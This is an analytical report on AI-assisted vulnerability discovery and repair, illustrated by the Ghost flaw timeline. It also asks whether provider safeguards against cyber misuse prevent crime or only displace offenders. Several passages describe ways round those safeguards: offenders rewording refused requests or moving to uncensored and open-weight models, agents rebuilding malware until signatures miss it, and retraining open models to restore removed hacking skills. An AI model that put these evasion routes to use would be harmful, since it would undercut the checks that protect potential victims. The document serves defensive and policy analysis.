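In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. More than 33,000 of these, together with a smaller number from Anthropic's own scans, had so far been rated severe. The company based the figures on a survey that only some partners answered, and it expects the true effect to be at least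 five times higher. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, and none of these totals measures how many flaws the partners repaired.

### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Ghost is open-source software for running blogs and news sites. In February 2026, Claude found a flaw in it that let anyone on the internet read a site's database, including a key that gives control of the whole site. OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the flaw was present from version 3.24 until version 6.19.1 fixed it. It credits Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who checked the flaw himself before reporting it to Ghost.

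The table gives a timeline of the flaw, using dates from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026) and *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) by XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Claude finds the flaw; Ghost receives the report and acknowledges it | – |
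| 16 February | Ghost releases a repair | 0 |
| 19 February | The flaw becomes public | 3 |
| 7 May | XLab detects attacks that use it | 80 |
| 10 May | XLab has confirmed 156 affected sites | 83 |
| 17 May | XLab has counted more than 700 | 90 |
| 3 June | Anthropic publishes its technical report | 107 |

Finding and repairing the flaw took about a day, but almost three months later hundreds of site owners had still not installed the repair. The attackers altered articles on these sites so that visitors saw a fake "prove you are human" page, which tricked them into running malicious software. At least two groups were competing for the same sites, and one site that had removed the first group's code soon carried the second's.

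Anthropic's usual rule is to publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. The delay is meant to give people time to update, but it did little for Ghost's users because the flaw was public within three days of the repair. Ghost could hardly have kept it secret for long, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source code and see what changed. Without the announcement, the attackers might never have found the flaw, or they might have found it before there was a repair to install.

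### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Ghost's maintainers were unusually quick. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and its public dashboard counts the flaws that reach each stage. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic and from a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the latest update of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

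| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The dashboard stops at repair, and Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed the repaired versions.

Most of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about the flaw. Outside security firms try to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without review, which left roughly 28,000 neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer. Maintainers then take about two weeks on average to fix a severe flaw. Several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written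 bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had been repaired, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic answers that publishing details before people update would help attackers, and the Ghost case supports this. Withholding them does mean that outsiders have to trust the totals for longer.

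Anthropic's records disagree about how many flaws maintainers have repaired. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September. The count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had already reported that the two records did not match. VulnCheck employs Garrity and sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the argument, but even the higher figure is a small fraction of the flaws found.

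The findings also seem less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as severe and maintainers rated 51.3 percent as severe. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had nine still to assess. The 94 percent confirmation rate does not contradict this, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix.

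VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic, one of them the Ghost flaw. This is weak evidence either way about the danger, though VulnCheck treats it as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. Rapid7, another security company, found that attackers exploited about 0.8 percent of newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired flaws before attackers learned of them.

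Repairs go faster when the company that runs the tool also owns the code. Customers used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. The model drafts each repair and a person has to approve it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

OpenAI's Codex Security works similarly. It works out how someone might attack a program, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment, and proposes repairs for a person to review. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the tool had found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws in a month of testing, and in April it credited the tool with helping to fix more than 3,000 severe flaws. Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 security repairs over six months. That figure is small, but it is a count of repairs instead of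 findings.

### How quickly attackers and defenders move

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024 (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few flaws exploited long before anyone noticed can make the average much earlier.

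Defenders are getting slower at fixing security flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as summarised by Information Security Buzz (2026), found that the median time to repair a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in 2025. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31 percent of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13 percent. Verizon's researchers blame this more on the patching workload than on attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though new models will probably make it worse.

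These figures give a rough idea of how much a head start helps. Glasswing began 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. If the model finds a flaw on the first day, the maintainer takes two weeks to repair it and an organisation takes the median 43 days to install the repair, the repair is in place six days before the release. Half of organisations take longer. Fable's safeguards extended the lead, but Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon.

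Finding more flaws can also add to the problem. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, but customers' IT staff have no more time to install them. Attackers can also learn from each patch where the flaw was. Anthropic lists rushing to exploit newly patched flaws among the habits of opportunistic criminals, and an agent makes this easier. A provider would therefore probably protect more people by concentrating on software that is exposed to the internet and that attackers tend to target than by reporting as many flaws as it can.

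OpenAI is working with network security companies that can block likely attacks at the edge of a customer's network before a repair arrives. These blocking rules are a stopgap, since an attacker may find a variation they miss.

### Proofs and safer code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Testing checks only some inputs, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. A separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

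Formal verification used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. For one RISC-V chip library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

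A proof covers only the properties and conditions it states. Many of the flaws published on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, so proofs about memory could remove a large group of them. The Ghost flaw was a mistake in how a program built its database queries, so a memory proof would not have caught it. No proof about a library can stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

Google applied a less demanding version of the same idea when it used CodeMender to add automatic checks to parts of libwebp, an image library that attackers had exploited to break into iPhones. Google says the checks would have made that flaw, and most others of the same type in the library, impossible to exploit. Fixing a whole type of flaw at once helps with the patching problem because users need to install one update instead of dozens.

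Providers also influence security through the new code their agents write. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which roughly 44 percent of AI code-writing tasks introduced a security flaw. The rate depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose, so it doesn't mean 44 percent of AI-written code is unsafe, but it is high enough to matter when so many people build software this way. Repairs can also introduce new flaws.

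A provider can train its models to prefer safe methods, run a security review before an agent finishes a job, and have the agent warn the user about a library with known flaws. Clarke's approach favours making such measures the default, because a beginner who asks for a website is unlikely to ask for it to be secure. These measures also depend less on other people than any other form of target hardening, since the provider controls the agent, although users can still ignore its warnings.

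### What hardening has achieved elsewhere

The best evidence that hardening prevents crime comes from cars. An electronic immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless the car recognises a chip in the key. The European Union required one in every new car from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The Engine Immobiliser*, compared Dutch cars built before and after the rule. They estimated that the device cut car theft by roughly half between 1995 and 2008, after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars.

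The manufacturer fitted the immobiliser, so drivers did not have to buy, install or remember anything. Automatic updates come closest to this, while the Ghost repair was more like a free lock that each owner had to collect and fit.

Login protection has produced the largest measured effects in computing. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a takeover by 99.2 percent overall and by 98.6 percent when the password had already leaked. Dedicated apps worked better than texted codes.

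Microsoft sells the system it studied and did not randomly assign people to use it. More careful organisations may have adopted it first, which would exaggerate the effect. The study also provides little evidence about determined attackers. Much everyday attack traffic is automated password guessing. Multi-factor authentication is extremely good at stopping that, but it is less useful against someone who steals a session after login, as the tokens in Okta's data show.

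Telling owners that they are vulnerable has a much weaker effect. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, was discovered in 2014, researchers scanned the internet for affected systems and emailed some of the operators. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reports that about 40 percent of those operators had installed the fix roughly a week later, compared with 27 percent of operators who had not yet been emailed.

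Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, then ran a larger experiment on how to notify the people responsible for several kinds of insecure system. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, but most recipients still did nothing, and many who acted fixed only part of the problem. Reminders made no difference. Ten years later, XLab contacted the owners of hacked Ghost sites, and the vast majority never replied.

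A provider that finds flaws in other people's systems should therefore expect warnings to help only a minority of the people it warns. It would probably achieve more by persuading a hosting company to update all its customers' sites at once.

### When offenders use the same abilities

Security products recognise much malicious software by its signature, a pattern taken from earlier copies. This defence is weaker when offenders have agents too. Agents used by GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group described earlier, kept changing any tool that security products detected until it no longer raised an alarm. According to Anthropic, some of the group's software was also designed to freeze security updates on the victim's computer, which would have stopped new signatures from arriving.

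Signatures will still catch people who reuse old tools, probably including many beginners. They will probably only briefly delay a group that can make new tools automatically.

Once a flaw is removed, rebuilding does not help an attacker, who has to find another flaw. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, used agents to search for new flaws on a large scale. The agents worked around the clock, examining the software of network and security appliances for likely flaws and testing them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also found several in a major product designed to detect intruders, and tried to break into government appliances. Buying another security product therefore also gives intruders more code to attack.

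This puts defenders and offenders in a race to search the same code. Defenders gain more if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. There are some signs of such overlap. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already repaired before Anthropic reported them, and by November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. But some of those duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated findings, so they do not reliably measure how often separate searchers find the same flaws.

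Phishing-resistant login also works fairly well. An agent can write a convincing fake login page in any language, but a passkey won't work on it. However, the group behind GTG-20006 mostly got its victims to approve its access through the genuine sign-in process for cloud email, which a passkey does not necessarily prevent. Administrators can switch off that sign-in method for staff who don't need it.

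The table compares these measures. The last column is a judgement based on the cases, since nobody has tested the measures against each other.

| Measure | What an offender with an agent can do | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection signatures | Rebuild the tool until nothing recognises it | Poorly |
| Relying on an unusual or obscure set-up | Have the agent work out how it functions | Poorly |
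| Alerts on unusual behaviour | Change tools, though he still has to copy data and create logins | Partly |
| Removing a flaw | Search for a different one | Well, where owners install the repair |
| Phishing-resistant login | Steal a session, or trick the victim into approving access | Well against fake login pages |
| Switching off unneeded features | Look elsewhere | Well |

### Small organisations and old equipment

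Glasswing's partners have security teams that can check thousands of findings. Personal blogs and other independent sites made up 48 percent of the hacked Ghost sites, and their owners may not have known there was a fix to install. Other hacked sites belonged to universities, charities and medical organisations. A provider could offer all these sites a free scan without helping them much, because the fix already existed.

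These owners need someone to do the maintenance for them. Hosting companies can do this for websites, and software makers can do it by turning on automatic updates. AI providers can make the work cheaper by giving their best tools to those companies first. They can also support the volunteers who maintain the open-source code those companies rely on. OpenAI gives selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to Codex Security and credits to pay for its models. Anthropic partners with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through bug reports.

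Old routers and similar devices are harder to protect because manufacturers eventually stop releasing fixes for them. Owners may keep using them for years because they still work. M-Trends says that espionage groups target devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. If a model finds a flaw in a discontinued device, publishing it shows attackers how to get in, and the owner has no fix to install. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the owner unaware of it, and an attacker's agent may find it too.

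The owner can replace the device, disconnect it from the internet or put a newer one in front of it, all of which cost money. Europe's immobiliser rule had a similar gap. It applied only to new cars, so older ones stayed easy to steal until they wore out. An owner wouldn't notice an office router wearing out, and some routers in use today will probably still be running when attackers have much better tools.

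## Whether blocked offenders move elsewhere

Account friction, monitoring and gating affect only the customers of the provider that uses them. The usual objection is that a blocked offender will switch to another tool, so blocking them makes nobody safer.

A blocked offender has four main alternatives. The quickest is to switch to a rival provider, and the novice who broke into 14 companies was already using both Claude and Codex. An older model may be good enough, and the same company may still sell it. He can use an open-weight model on his own machines or through a company that hosts one. He can also work without AI, as intruders did until a few years ago. Stolen access to the blocked model is a different problem, because it gets around the block.

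The objection is completely right only if every blocked offender switches and the substitute works just as well.

### Displacement of other crimes

Criminologists have tested the same objection to locks, cameras and street lighting. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, found 102 evaluations of situational measures that allowed them to look for displacement. Across the 574 observations in those evaluations, they saw displacement in 26 percent and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the fall in crime the measure produced.

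These counts are rough. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. A single evaluation could also contribute many of the 574 observations.

Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that displacement was far from inevitable and that diffusion of benefits seemed more likely. Displacement also appears uncommon when a measure covers a medium-sized or large area.

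This evidence offers AI providers limited reassurance because most of it concerns physical places, where a burglar who leaves his usual streets has to travel and learn a new area. Switching AI models can take minutes, and the offender may not have to change his agent program. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, ran most of its tests of Kimi inside Anthropic's Claude Code. The crime prevention evaluations may also miss offenders who moved far away or took up a different crime.

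Diffusion of benefits is possible with AI too. Someone who gets a warning from Claude may assume that his use of Codex is monitored as well, and repairing a software flaw protects the software's owner against attackers using any model. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

The best-known case of displacement involves steering column locks, which stop a thief from steering a car even if he can start it. In the early 1960s, West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell by more than half. Britain required them in 1971, but only on new cars. At first, this mainly shifted thefts from new cars to old ones.

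A provider acting alone is in the same position as Britain. Its safeguards cover only its own models, and the strictest ones often apply only to the newest models. Anthropic kept selling Opus after it put its hacking classifiers on Fable, and the intruders it caught were using its less protected models.

Partial coverage can still prevent a lot of crime. The European immobiliser rule had the same limit, yet it cut Dutch car theft by roughly half. But both car measures covered a growing share of cars over time, as owners scrapped the unprotected ones. Unprotected AI models, by contrast, are becoming more numerous, and the latest are usually the best.

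### A formula for the share prevented

The objection can be turned into a simple formula:

share prevented = share blocked × (1 − share who switch × effectiveness of the substitute)

The share blocked is the fraction of the harm from misusing a model that its safeguards prevent on that model. The substitute's effectiveness is how much harm an offender can do with it, compared with what he could have done with the blocked model.

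Suppose a provider blocks 60 percent of the harm, half of the blocked offenders switch to a substitute, and the substitute lets them do 70 percent as much harm. Then 35 percent (0.5 × 0.7) of the blocked harm happens anyway and 65 percent does not, so the provider prevents 39 percent (0.6 × 0.65) of the original harm. The next table changes one figure at a time, except in the last row.

| Case (illustrative figures) | Blocked | Switch | Substitute's effectiveness | Prevented |
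|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 70% | 39% |
| Stronger safeguards | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58.5% |
| Weaker safeguards | 30% | 50% | 70% | 19.5% |
| Few switch | 60% | 20% | 70% | 51.6% |
| Everyone switches | 60% | 100% | 70% | 18% |
| Poor substitute | 60% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Equally good substitute | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyone switches to an equally good substitute | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

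In the last case, better safeguards would achieve nothing, because the offenders they blocked would do the same harm elsewhere. Blocking could even increase harm. If they all switched to a substitute that was 20 percent more useful to them, harm would rise by 12 percent of the original amount. The man in the Talos logs did switch, giving up on a model that kept refusing and getting what he wanted from an uncensored one.

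The formula treats all blocked offenders as equally harmful, but the most committed are probably the most likely to switch and the most dangerous. If the half who switch would have caused 80 percent of the blocked harm, the provider in the example prevents about 26 percent instead of 39.

The four alternatives also differ in quality, and the same 39 percent can come from a mixture of them.

| What blocked offenders do (illustrative figures) | Share of offenders | Effectiveness | Share of blocked harm that still happens |
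|---|---|---|---|
| Use a rival provider | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Use an older model | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Use an open-weight model | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Carry on without AI | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Give up | 50% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | – | 35% |

The real value of each term is uncertain. In the recovered logs, for example, the share blocked varied with what the offender asked for.

### How many switch

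The limited evidence on switching suggests that casual and committed offenders behave very differently. When PayPal cut off the booter (DDoS-for-hire service) vDOS, few vDOS customers switched to Bitcoin, whereas the people in the recovered agent logs usually reworded a refused request.

Offenders' attitudes to new tools suggest that some who are blocked will return to their old methods. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024), a security company's study of criminal AI services, argues that criminals want an easy life and adopt a new tool only if it pays better than what already works for them. A phisher with reliable templates may therefore not look for a second model if the first refuses him.

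TrendAI also found that criminals were wary of using services like ChatGPT directly because they feared being tracked. Running a model on their own machine removes that worry, so monitoring might push careful offenders towards open-weight models even if no provider blocks their access.

Criminals are unlikely to build a substitute themselves. According to TrendAI, they seemed to have given up training their own models by 2024 because it cost too much and tricking existing models was easier. TrendAI also warned that cheaper training and better open models could lead them to try again. Since then, downloading a strong model has become much easier than making one.

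### How good the substitutes are

In general ability, the best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones, which their developers keep on their own computers. For each open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had beaten its score by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

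Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind the frontier in hacking ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

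When models improve quickly, one that is a few months behind can be much less capable. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 never got the browser to run code of its choosing, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20 flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times.

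By December, the comparison looked different. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. The table gives the results as reported in Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
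| Same kind of network with tighter security; the model starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI had switched off Mythos's safeguards but used Kimi as released, and Kimi refused none of its requests. Ordinary customers cannot use Mythos with its hacking abilities unlocked, so Kimi, which is open-weight, is now probably more useful to most offenders for breaking into networks than anything Anthropic will sell them.

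The tests were easier than real attacks in important ways. No defenders were watching, alerts had no consequences, and the first two networks contained a planted route to the goal. With so few attempts, the tests could also have missed modest differences between the models.

Closed models still have an advantage on the third network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into in every run they completed. A single figure for a substitute's effectiveness is therefore misleading. An open-weight model may be nearly as good as a much newer closed one against a small company with ordinary weaknesses, but almost useless against a well-secured network.

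Most of the offenders in Anthropic's and Talos's records attacked organisations that had ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Gating access to the strongest models does little to protect those victims from an offender willing to switch to another model. It does more for an organisation once it has secured its network.

### What substitutes cost offenders

Hughes and colleagues found forum members complaining that open-weight models were slow and of lower quality. Those complaints were made before mid-December 2025, when the gap was wider, so they are probably out of date about quality. They may still be fair about speed for people who run a model at home.

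The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. The news site Forkast reports that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card typically has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than 40 cards. An offender could load the model into slower memory and wait much longer for each answer, or use a smaller model that makes more mistakes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it probably needs about as much memory.

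An offender doesn't have to run the model himself. AISI tested K3.1 Pro through an API, and Faisal reports that each successful run cost about $42. An offender would also pay for the failures, so if one run in ten succeeded, a break-in might cost a few hundred dollars. That is little to an extortionist who demands $75,000, though it might put off a student. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the price of the best open model at 60 percent of the closed leader's, so switching would save many users money.

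An offender who uses a hosted model again has an account that the hosting company can monitor or close. He could instead rent powerful machines by the hour and install the model on them, and the company that owns the machines would normally see little of what he asked the model to do. An offender who runs a model himself has to accept slower work, higher expense or worse results, but a well-organised group can cope with all three.

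### Removing material before release

Most safeguards can be removed once a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it without a classifier, which is a separate program. Developers can instead remove hacking material from the training data so that the model learns less about hacking. Nobody can switch this off, although someone could try to teach the model the missing material.

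Moonshot's model Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during the later stages of training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

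Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, to measure their effect. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

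| Model | Flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. This is probably because writing exploits depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve. Deeper cuts would probably make the model worse at the work its customers pay for.

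Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from extending the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts also kept the model below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open-weight model in the table at writing exploits.

The cuts are useful restraint, but an offender who cares only about exploits can download the DeepSeek model instead. Someone who mainly wants to move through a company's network may not notice the cuts, because K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. The two results are compatible, since AISI did not test exploit writing and Moonshot's test did not involve whole networks.

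An offender could also undo some of the cuts by training the model on security material, or by giving it the relevant documents while it works. The training takes skill and expensive computing, which would stop most beginners. A state could do it, and would need to do it only once if it shared the retrained model.

Removing abilities from open models also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. A provider can restore a closed model's abilities for a hospital's security team through trusted access, but removing an ability from a downloadable model removes it for everyone.

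### What providers could do together

Joint action would move providers closer to West Germany's position. If every leading provider of closed models blocked the same requests and watched for the same habits, an offender could no longer avoid these controls by switching providers.

In the illustrative mixture of offenders above, 20 percent went to a rival provider. Suppose the rivals now block them too, and half of these offenders give up while the other half use an open-weight model that is 70 percent as good. The share of blocked harm that still happens falls from 35 to 24 percent, and the share prevented rises from 39 to about 46 percent. The gain is worthwhile but limited, because open-weight and older models are still available.

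The effect could be larger for offenders who need the best models. Few companies can train them, and the methamphetamine case suggests that restrictions work better when there are few suppliers. No open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network, so a common standard for releasing models of that strength would leave offenders without an equal substitute for a while.

Developers of open-weight models could also act together, since Moonshot's cuts would be harder to avoid by switching models if DeepSeek, Amazon and others made similar ones. There are few of these companies, but they work under different governments, and any that kept the hacking material would have a better product to sell to security teams. It might be easier for each company to publish the same comparison as Moonshot, so that outsiders could see which cuts reduced hacking ability and how much they affected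 other work.

Companies that host open-weight models could check their customers and monitor usage as providers of closed models do. This would push the remaining offenders towards running models themselves, which is slower or more expensive. Competition law may limit agreements between rivals about whom to serve, so a shared technical standard is probably easier to defend than a shared list of banned customers.

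### What a delay is worth

Even if every offender eventually finds an equally good substitute, a block can still prevent the harm they would have done in the meantime. The delay also helps defenders if they use the time.

Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April 2026. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor on AISI's networks, came out in November, so those defenders had about seven months before anyone could download a model of similar strength. At the typical speeds described earlier, repairing a flaw and installing the repair takes 57 days, about half of a four-month delay. If the gap in hacking ability shrank to the 64 days that Raschka measured for general ability, defenders would have only a week to spare.

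If the gap between closed and open-weight models holds, AISI can also use what closed models do today to estimate when people will be able to do the same without safeguards. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. GPT-6 Astra can already break into a network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could. An organisation that is safe from downloadable models now may therefore have about a year, and possibly much less, to prepare for ones that can break into such a network.

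A constant delay also has a lasting benefit, because offenders who depend on open-weight models will always be some months behind defenders who can use the newest closed ones. This helps organisations whose security staff have access to those models and time to act on what they find, but not the owner of a discontinued router that no longer gets security updates.

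## Measuring whether safeguards prevent crime

To work out what share of harm its safeguards prevent, a provider needs to know how much misuse they block and what blocked offenders do next. No provider publishes either. Providers do publish counts of banned accounts, rates of blocked requests and descriptions of individual cases, which are easy to mistake for evidence that crime has fallen.

### What bans, blocks and case reports count

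The number of bans depends both on how many offenders there are and on what share of them the provider catches. Suppose a provider bans 800 accounts one year and 1,600 the next. The table shows three situations that would produce this increase.

| Illustrative figures | Offenders | Share caught | Bans | Offenders not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 7,200 |
| Second year, if misuse doubles | 16,000 | 10% | 1,600 | 14,400 |
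| Second year, if detection doubles | 8,000 | 20% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Second year, if misuse halves and detection quadruples | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 | 2,400 |

An outsider who sees only the bans cannot tell better detection from a change in offenders' behaviour. The provider may not be able to either, because it doesn't know how many offenders it missed. It does know when it introduced a new classifier, but Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that the two are hard to separate even with that knowledge.

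The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of whether a safeguard prevents crime. Someone who rewords a refused request ten times before getting an answer may add ten blocks to the total, while someone who gives up at once adds one. The total can therefore rise as a safeguard gets worse at stopping people. It also includes legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

Case reports cover only offenders whom the safeguards did not stop at first, so they leave out people who gave up when asked for a phone number or never tried because they expected the provider to catch them. Shops have the same problem, since they can count the thieves they catch but not those a guard deters. Criminologists address it by counting crimes instead of arrests and comparing the count with that of a similar place without a guard. This is harder for an AI provider, because the crimes happen on victims' computers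 and a blocked offender may commit the crime with another company's model.

### How little researchers have tested

Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2022), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles from computer science, criminology and criminal justice. They found that most research used only a few of the 25 techniques and rarely explained how a technique would reduce opportunities for cybercrime. The review describes how researchers have applied the approach, so the 352 articles are not all tests of whether it works.

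There are far fewer real tests, and in 2021 only the experiments with warning banners met NSCR's standard. *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) to Prevent Cybercrimes* (Ho, 2024) still listed a lack of robust experiments among the gaps in the research. Ho also surveyed 213 cybersecurity professionals about how they saw the role of place manager. The results are useful for designing a measure but don't show whether it reduces crime.

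In a newer search, from early 2023, researchers sorting security controls into the 25 techniques screened 1,788 articles and found 53 relevant to preventing cybercrime. Of those, 24 were about removing excuses, 17 about increasing risk and only four about increasing effort, which is the main way that account friction, capability gating and target hardening work. The researchers searched for the techniques by name, so they probably missed many studies of passwords or software updates that don't use crime-prevention terms.

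Research on neighbouring subjects has similar weaknesses. Prenzler (2019), in *What works in fraud prevention*, found only two fraud prevention projects that met the best scientific standards and 17 more with some evidence of a likely benefit. Most of these projects compared the same group before and after the change, often over a year or less. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers. Most report that training works, but most also lack an experimental design and many have small samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

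### An attempt to measure AI's effect on crime

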